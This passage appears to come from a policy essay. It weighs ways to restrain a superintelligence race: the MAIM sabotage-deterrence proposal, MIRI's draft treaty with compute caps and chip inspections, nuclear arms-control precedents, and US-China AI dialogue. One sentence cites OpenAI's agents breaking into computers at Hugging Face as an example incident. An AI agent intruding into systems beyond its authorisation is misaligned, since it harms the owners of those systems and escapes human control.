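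How long the United States can control the supply of advanced chips depends partly on China's chip industry. DeepSeek is already trying to move its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Amodei and others favour export controls to enlarge the American lead, but these controls give other Chinese companies a reason to make the same move. If they succeed, there will be a second supply of advanced chips outside American control. The two governments could still monitor both supplies together, but Washington could no longer slow China by withholding American chips.

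Barnett wants chipmaking equipment to go only to countries likely to accept inspection, and suggests that small buyers rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Other countries could then use AI while inspectors knew where the chips were. But whoever controls the data centres can cut off a customer, as Zhipu's reported delays illustrate. China would need strong assurances of continued access before it stopped trying to make its own advanced chips.

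## Mutual threats of sabotage

A state that trails in AI can still damage the leader's data centres. Two or three states near the frontier might therefore restrain one another by threatening sabotage, even if none could rule the rest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

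### What the proposal says

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

The threats form an escalation ladder. It starts with spying, which states do anyway. The next steps are covert interference with training, open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next.

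Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep the arrangement stable. States would explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and eventually let inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, verify the distinction.

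The proposal combines a prediction that powerful states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, whether or not anyone recommends it, with advice to manage this impulse openly. The advice makes sense even to people who dislike sabotage if the prediction is right, but following it could create a new danger if the prediction is wrong.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, reduces the argument to three claims and two conclusions. Dividing it into five premises makes it easier to see where the critics disagree:

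1. A rival's project looks like a threat to survival.
2. Other states can see the threat in time.
3. They can disable the project at a bearable cost.
4. The rival believes that they will.
5. The rival then holds back, instead of protecting or hiding its project or retaliating.

Someone who accepted only the first three would expect attacks. The threat can prevent them only if the rival believes it and holds back.

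### A threat to survival

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the main critics. Like Aschenbrenner, they think sole access to superintelligence could bring military dominance, perhaps even over nuclear powers. An American promise to use the system only peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even an ally would have reason to worry, because it would suffer too if the developer lost control.

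Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that any state could get that far ahead. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examines the assumption that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly in an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems.

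*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, raises a broader objection. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the others or when a rival had to strike.

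Mazarr accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts. He finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, neither government yet feels the fear that MAIM relies on, so the prediction describes a possible future rather than current policy.

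Some critics also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, or military hackers to prepare attacks on its data centres. This is a good reason to expect preparations, but armed forces prepare many attacks they never carry out.

War games provide a little evidence about what leaders might do under pressure. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players represent governments and companies in an AI race. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the frontrunner from deploying transformative AI. The players risked nothing by attacking, so the game is better evidence that people will think of such an attack than that a president would order one.

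### Seeing the threat in time

A state that relies on sabotage must know what its rival is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a state could miss an advance that lets its rival dominate, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack needlessly.

A large share of alarms can be false even when intelligence is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in any given year, and that spies detect 90% of real bids but also report a bid in 5% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. A government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

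Cutting false reports to 1% would reduce the share of attacks that are mistaken to about 17%, so better inspection could help a great deal. But a state that waits for stronger evidence will miss more real bids, or notice them later.

The judgement would be easier if a state announced a clear red line, an act that it would answer with sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They think sabotage would clearly be justified in that case.

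David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years. If it proved faster, they say, inspection could help states agree on an earlier red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) states the underlying assumption that there is some level of progress other states can both detect and interrupt before smarter systems follow.

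Crossing the red line would also be hard to detect at any speed. AI already does part of the work of building its successors, and companies could hand over the rest a little at a time. From outside, a laboratory whose researchers still made the important decisions would look much like one where AI made them, because both would use the same chips, buildings and electricity.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave.

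Neither comparison fits very well. Everyone can see a national blackout, whereas a recursion might be visible only to people inside the laboratory. Vague laws work partly because a court decides what "reasonable" means, and the losing side has to accept the ruling. The United States and China have no court above them, so each would decide for itself when the other had gone too far.

### What an attack could disable

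Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI is easy to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Better protection would take time and money that developers would rather spend on staying competitive.

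Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND reached the opposite conclusion, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both claims may be true, because spoiling one training run is much easier than destroying a country's ability to start another.

The value of an attack also depends on how fast the target is adding chips. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips still arrive on schedule, the stock after t years, as a multiple of what it was before the attack, is

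3^t − 0.9.

If the attack also cuts the supply of new chips by 90% for good, the stock is always a tenth of what it would have been, or 0.1 × 3^t. These formulas give the following delays to a project, compared with when it would otherwise have had enough chips:

| Chips the project needs | Delay if only existing chips are lost | Delay if new supply also falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **As many as the country had before the attack** | 7 months | 25 months |
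| **Three times as many** | 3 months | 25 months |
| **Nine times as many** | 1 month | 25 months |

The figures are invented, and a real attack would probably also frighten the investors who pay for new data centres. But the figures illustrate why bombing data centres might achieve little against a country that is building quickly and determined to continue. An attacker would have to cut off new chips as well, or keep attacking.

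Cutting off new chips would do far more collateral damage, because an attack on the few factories that make high-end AI chips would harm many countries outside the dispute and perhaps the attacker's own AI industry.

The target could also reallocate its remaining chips. If its leading laboratory had been using a quarter of the country's chips and an attack destroyed three-quarters of the total, the government could give the laboratory all those that remained. The laboratory would have as many chips as before, although the rest of the economy would have none. Researchers would also still know the methods they had learned before the attack.

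Sabotage therefore looks more likely to delay a programme than to end it. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly hope that MAIM can prevent destabilising projects for some years, until states have a more stable arrangement that they can verify. Whether the delay is worth the risk depends on how states use the time, and they might find it hard to negotiate just after one has attacked the other.

### Whether the rival would believe it

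A threat to start a war over an uncertain intelligence report is hard to believe, especially when the other side has nuclear weapons. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the earlier RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), raises this as one of its main objections. A state might also hope to finish first, because if it built superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could block the attack and make its rival's threat ineffective.

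Threats on the lower steps of the ladder are easier to believe, because states already spy on one another and break into one another's computers without going to war. They are also easier to withstand, since a state that lost a few weeks of training to a cyberattack could fix the weakness and start again. As is common in coercion, the threats a state would most readily carry out under MAIM are therefore the ones least likely to deter its rival.

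Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim may not know who attacked it, and that retaliation for AI sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of MAD, under which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. A developer therefore has reason to worry about sabotage whoever carries it out.

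This is a good answer if sabotage works by force, because a training run can be ruined without anyone knowing why. It is less satisfactory if sabotage is meant to change the rival's mind. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that when talks fail, a rival can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. But a developer may mistake an anonymous act for a technical fault, or blame the wrong country. To convey a demand, the saboteur has to reveal itself, which also gives the victim someone to retaliate against.

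A state might find it easier to threaten an attack that enforced a rule states had already accepted. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. A developer under such a moratorium would at least know which rule it had broken, whereas under MAIM's minimal form it may know only that a rival has become alarmed.

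Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Opinion may change, but until governments widely accept sabotage as self-defence, a state that carries it out risks looking like the aggressor, and its rival can count on that risk to make it hesitate.

### Whether the rival would hold back

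A state may continue its AI programme even if it believes a rival's threat of sabotage. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the programme survives.

The reasoning can be put in a simple formula. Count holding back as 0. Let G be the gain from reaching superintelligence, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and L what the state loses through sabotage beyond the programme it would have given up anyway. Holding back is at least as good as racing when

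s × L ≥ (1 − s) × G.

If a racer would lose nothing from sabotage (L = 0), racing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of success. If sabotage works 90% of the time, L must be at least a ninth of G, the gain from success, to deter a racer. If it works half the time, L must be at least as large as G. L includes the money wasted on a ruined project and would also include any damage to the rest of the economy. But G is enormous for a government that thinks superintelligence will decide its future.

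Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps racing. The rival might choose safer methods if the threat were aimed at the riskiest ones, such as a recursion. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it protected its projects while refusing all talks and inspections, the others would know it was hostile and could justify stronger action.

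The point about safer methods is the most useful for slowing a race. A developer that can still sell AI and do research with people in charge loses less by complying, so a smaller threat may be enough. The inference that a country is hostile because it protects its data centres is much weaker. A country that expects sabotage has reason to guard them, whatever it plans to do with them. Acheson's line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues would not apply, because the country would be facing a real threat.

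### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have sabotaged or bombed nuclear programmes several times, and the results give some idea of what attacks on AI projects might achieve. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to operate. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor but secretly tried to enrich uranium instead, and inspectors discovered the size of that effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

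Stuxnet was a computer program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 and early 2010. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from very little to about two years. Iran went on enriching uranium, and the attack did not lead to a war. Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the lower steps of the MAIM ladder. It suggests that covert sabotage can stay limited, but also that its effects may soon wear off.

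In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites for twelve days, and the United States bombed three of them, including the underground plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. In July Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer check what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

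In all three cases the attackers gained time. After Osirak and the 2025 strikes, outsiders also knew less about what the target was doing. For AI, a one-year delay could matter more than in these cases, since the gap between the United States and China is only months. But a loss of visibility would also do more harm, because MAIM depends on each side being able to watch the other.

The most important difference is that neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so Israel and the United States could bomb their reactors and enrichment plants without risking nuclear retaliation. The United States and China could not attack each other's data centres with the same confidence. These cases are therefore better evidence of how a target rebuilds than of whether a government would dare to strike a nuclear power.

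### Resilience in place of sabotage

Mazarr proposes replacing the threats with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither would fully trust the promise, each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to damage. Each would spread out, hide and defend its data centres.

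A second strategy from RAND has a similar aim. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against new weapons that a rival designs with AI. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

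Both strategies follow Jervis's point about missile submarines, that neither side gains by striking first if the other can still retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic, because it depends on each side staying both ready to attack and vulnerable to attack.

The comparison with submarines is limited because a hidden AI project keeps improving and may produce the weapon that the other side fears, whereas a hidden submarine protects its owner's ability to retaliate without affecting the other side's submarines. A rival can tolerate this if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. But if one project could suddenly pull far ahead, resilience would protect the project that most alarmed everyone else, and the promise not to attack it would be very hard to keep.

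Resilience also does not end the race. It might make war less likely, and a state that felt safer might hurry less, but it gives no one the power to stop a developer that is about to lose control of its AI. Mazarr deals with that danger mainly through better warning, safer AI and emergency preparation, which may be enough for serious accidents but perhaps not for a superintelligence.

### A security dilemma of its own

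Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence and that the real aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. Each side in a security dilemma could make this argument. Washington would describe its preparations for sabotage as a precaution against a Chinese bid for superintelligence. But if Beijing found American hackers inside its power grid, it could not know that they would act only against such a bid.

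Beijing would then have reason to hide its data centres, prepare sabotage of its own, or speed up its AI development. The American government could take any of these as proof that it had been right to prepare. Unlike most security dilemmas, this one would include a standing threat to attack. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity.

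Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war even if nobody had written about MAIM. This is a fair point, with some theoretical support. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse.

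This result supports the prediction that states may sabotage one another, and it gives them a reason to look for a way to avoid this. But it does not show that mutual sabotage is stable or desirable.

MAIM meets some of the four conditions for an enforcer better than others. States can see large data centres but may misjudge what happens inside them, and they can reach some of their targets but perhaps not enough. The penalty would have to outweigh an enormous prize. Assurance is the weakest condition, because a state that held back would have only its rival's word that it would not be sabotaged, and its data centres would be exposed in the meantime.

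The measures that accompany the threats could ease the security dilemma. Remote data centres would reduce deaths, talks could prevent some misunderstandings, and inspections could reveal that a feared project was harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to cooperation, because states may accept inspections only when they have a strong reason to, and a promise to stop means little if nobody can punish a violation. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Each government can prepare its threats alone, but the threats make the dilemma worse, and most of the measures that would ease it require both governments to agree.

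## An enforcement body set up by treaty

States have no authority above them, but they can agree to create one. Unlike threats of sabotage, a treaty could provide a rule that states have accepted in advance and inspectors who can tell whether someone has broken it. Giving such a body power over the strongest states that create it is much harder.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The four researchers, including Barnett, work at MIRI. They want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

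### What the draft would ban

The draft limits the compute used in training because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Compute used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Above 10^24 FLOP** | Banned |
| **10^22 to 10^24 FLOP** | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
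| **Below 10^22 FLOP** | No permission or monitoring |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the main limit in mid-2025. Many of them have published weights, so a treaty could not stop people from running them, but it could stop large changes to them.

The ban would have stopped both GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 66 times as much compute as the draft allows, and Kimi K2.5 nearly six times. The limit is low partly because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

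For the same reason, the draft restricts research. Members would stop work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would monitor researchers, much as Barnett suggests in *The Closing Window*, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet nuclear scientists. A few people with ordinary computers might still develop a new kind of AI without anyone noticing.

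A technical body would run the agreement day to day and could change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. An Executive Council would sit above it, starting with only the United States and China as members, and could act only when both agreed.

### How inspectors would find hidden chips

Members would have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies could keep their large data centres, while owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.

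Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan could take part without signing the treaty, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

At each site, inspectors would check that nobody was training a forbidden model. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow connections would let a company run models for its customers but not train them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

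Detection is the most workable part of the draft, but it depends on how many chips a cheat would need to hide. Scher and colleagues judge how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes, and assume, optimistically, that an H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second in training. The table combines their judgements with this figure, on the assumption that the hidden chips work together smoothly.

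| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match GPT-5's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | Allowed without inspection | 2 years | 132 years |
| **100** | Starting to be difficult | 4 months | 21 years |
| **1,000** | Unclear | 12 days | 2 years |
| **10,000** | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 11 weeks |
| **100,000** | Easy | 3 hours | 8 days |

A group of chips small enough to escape notice could exceed the compute limit within months, but it would need years or decades to match the compute used to train a leading model of 2025. Inspectors therefore could not fully enforce the ban, but its strictness provides a margin of safety. Better training methods would shrink that margin.

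To find undeclared sites, members would rely on spies, whistleblowers, who the draft says would be offered asylum, and surprise visits called challenge inspections. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If a state had one hidden data centre and foreign intelligence had narrowed its location to 200 equally likely places, a year's 20 inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it. With only 25 possible places, the chance would be 80%. In the earlier example with a prize of 5 for racing alone, that improvement would cut the penalty needed to deter cheating from 20 to 2.5.

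The draft has a serious gap because a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these visits, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A veto would look suspicious and might prompt the other side to act, but it would keep inspectors from the evidence. Military data centres are another weak point. The draft allows less intrusive checks there to protect secrets, although a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to use those sites.

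### Who could punish the United States or China

If a state broke the rules or refused to join, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must announce what would end them. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

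These powers could work against most countries. If the United States and China worked together, they could cut off a smaller state's supply of chips and offer it supervised access to computing power if it joined. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the two alone would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years, so it matters that they press other countries to join.

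No member could coerce the United States or China in the same way. Either could veto a finding against itself in the Executive Council, and both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Between them, the regime would have to rely on each watching the other and threatening to respond to a violation by resuming its own AI programme or sabotaging the violator's. The promise not to retaliate would be hard to believe if one had just bombed the other's data centres.

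This is still an improvement on MAIM, because the threat would enforce an agreed limit and inspectors would supply evidence. But the response would have to come quickly. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run of GPT-5's size in about eight days. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other states perhaps a decade or more of warning. Scher and colleagues rejected that option because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

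The treaty could therefore work between two governments in a trust game, since each mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would work only if each side's threats deterred the other from breaking it.

Assurance, the fourth condition for an enforcer, is stronger in the draft than under MAIM but incomplete. Members that comply keep using AI, and the draft forbids using enforcement as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. But complying members also tell their rivals where their chips are. A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up its large groups of chips or making them unusable. A government that doubted its rival's good faith might hide some chips as insurance, which is the violation that everyone else would fear.

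Unlike the Baruch Plan of 1946, the MIRI draft lets both powers keep a veto, which makes the treaty easier for them to sign but harder to enforce against them.

### What the nuclear treaties enforced

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual model for a treaty on AI. It recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and nearly every other state has promised not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or door.

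The IAEA can inspect and report, but it relies on others to punish violators, and they have punished only weaker states. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it secretly tried to enrich uranium. Inspectors had been visiting the sites Iraq declared, and the agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared material. The agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea because of intelligence from other governments. North Korea refused, later left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

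Sanctions had more success with Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The assurance problem that Pauly describes arose in 2018, when the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Many people still count the treaty as a success, because far more states might have built them without it. A ban on superintelligence would fail with several such exceptions, and Scher and colleagues argue that even one would be too many. They cite older treaties as evidence that their methods are politically feasible, but don't claim that those treaties show the methods will work for AI.

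The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor model for restraining the strongest states, because it let them keep their weapons. The U.S.-Soviet missile treaties are closer to what the United States and China would need. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor former missile factories from outside for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the trucks that came out.

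| | Who gives something up | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | The IAEA | The Security Council, or states acting alone |
| **Missile treaties** | Both superpowers | Each other's inspectors and satellites | No outside body, but either side can leave |
| **MIRI's draft** | Every member | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Any member |

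The missile treaties show that two rivals can restrain each other without a central authority as long as both prefer the agreement to its collapse. The United States left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. The end of an AI treaty might be far more dangerous than the end of that one if superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage.

### The case against a treaty

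In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, argue that an agreement would leave the United States worse off than no agreement, because the same rules would bind it more tightly than China. American courts enforce treaties, so American companies would largely have to obey. The Chinese Communist Party is above China's courts and could quietly let Chinese companies ignore the rules. China also trails in AI models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it kept going.

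Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example is Germany after the First World War. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. They add that the Soviet Union also had a very poor record of compliance, while American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful arms control is politically impossible between states whose aims conflict, and they think this applies to the United States and China.

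Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. Some chips get past the existing controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Peaceful cooperation can also spread dangerous knowledge. Some of the technology and trained staff that countries gained through President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme ended up in weapons projects. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, tools and expertise instead. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing the verification argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

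The argument about verification is convincing for limits on how people use AI, but less so for a limit on training. The MIRI draft would have inspectors count chips and check whether anyone was training a large model, not judge every email that a model writes. Dodge and Hochberg rely on the same few chip factories and toolmakers as the treaty does. If smugglers can defeat an inspection system that both governments support, they can probably defeat export controls that one of them opposes.

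The argument about unequal compliance is stronger. On-site inspectors would reduce the inequality, because they could look for violations that Chinese courts would ignore. But in the Versailles example, everyone already knew of the violations, so better detection would not have helped. An American president who caught China cheating would have to choose between accepting it, resuming the race and risking a war. Resuming the race is the most believable response. It would be easier if the United States had kept its chips and researchers ready, but that readiness would make China worry that America was preparing to break out of the treaty first.

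At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but acknowledged some bad elements. The MIRI draft would require Chinese inspectors in American data centres and would give up the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks. Some members of Congress want much tighter restrictions than the president does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

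### Détente as a reply

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the conflict between the two powers is a reason for arms control. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He wants a rapid move to a new détente, like the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, but based on limits to AI. He expects less frantic competition between the superpowers to also reduce the need for "mafia-like behavior" by the leading American companies.

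His model is the period around 1960. In 1957 Henry Kissinger argued that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons was not credible, because it carried such a high risk of catastrophe. Five years later the Cuban missile crisis brought the world close to that catastrophe. The United States later sought agreements with the Soviet Union to limit arsenals, ban nuclear tests and stop the weapons from spreading.

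This history is a good answer to Gray. The two governments still had opposed aims and distrusted each other when they signed, but they shared a danger that neither could remove alone. It does not answer the objection about cheating because, as Aschenbrenner points out, cheating mattered less when each side had thousands of warheads.

The Cold War agreements also followed a serious scare. Scher and colleagues likewise expect governments to accept a treaty only once they understand the danger, and Ferguson, writing in June 2026, saw little sign of an agreement. An AI accident might push governments toward one, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons, but it could also lead a government to blame its rival and speed up development. If officials wait for such a scare, it would help to have tested inspection methods and reliable ways to communicate beforehand.

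### How far the two governments have gone

The US and Chinese governments took a step towards the second of these in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the United States. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

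The announcement left most of the channel's design open. InfoCom notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start operating, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, the critic of secrecy in AI development, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its own major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

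Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message from the other government could stop the victim's government from treating the attack as deliberate. The message would help only if it was honest and the receiver believed it, and a government might hesitate to reveal a failure that also showed how capable its companies' models had become.

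In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had established the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they were setting up the direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

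After Trump and Xi met in China later that month, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. It is a broader version of a 2024 understanding between the two countries that limited AI's control over nuclear weapons, but without a text, it is unclear which military decisions it covers. A commander under pressure might also approve whatever the machine recommends, a danger Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council described to VOA.

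| Measure | What it can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Inform, and calm a crisis if the message is believed | Which incidents count, and what each side must reveal |
| **Talks on risks and testing** | Inform each side about the other's fears and methods | Whether either will change what it builds |
| **Understanding on military decisions** | Reassure, if each side trusts the other's word | What the promise covers, and how anyone would check it |

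None of these measures coerces anyone. Neither government has to admit inspectors, give up chips or stop a training run, and neither has promised to punish the other for a violation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

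Scher and colleagues expect a treaty to develop in six stages. In the second, the two governments would set up secure communication channels, notify each other before major training runs, and confidentially disclose where their large data centres are. The notifications and disclosures would reveal much more about the race than an incident channel does, because each side would learn what the other was building before anything went wrong. The governments would test inspection methods together and negotiate a ban only in the third stage.

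## Who would restrain the enforcer

A body that can find and shut down every dangerous AI project can also shut down harmless ones, watch its critics and favour its friends. Assurance, the fourth condition for an enforcer, is therefore a problem even when the enforcer means well.

### The case for a single authority

The most powerful enforcer would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify.

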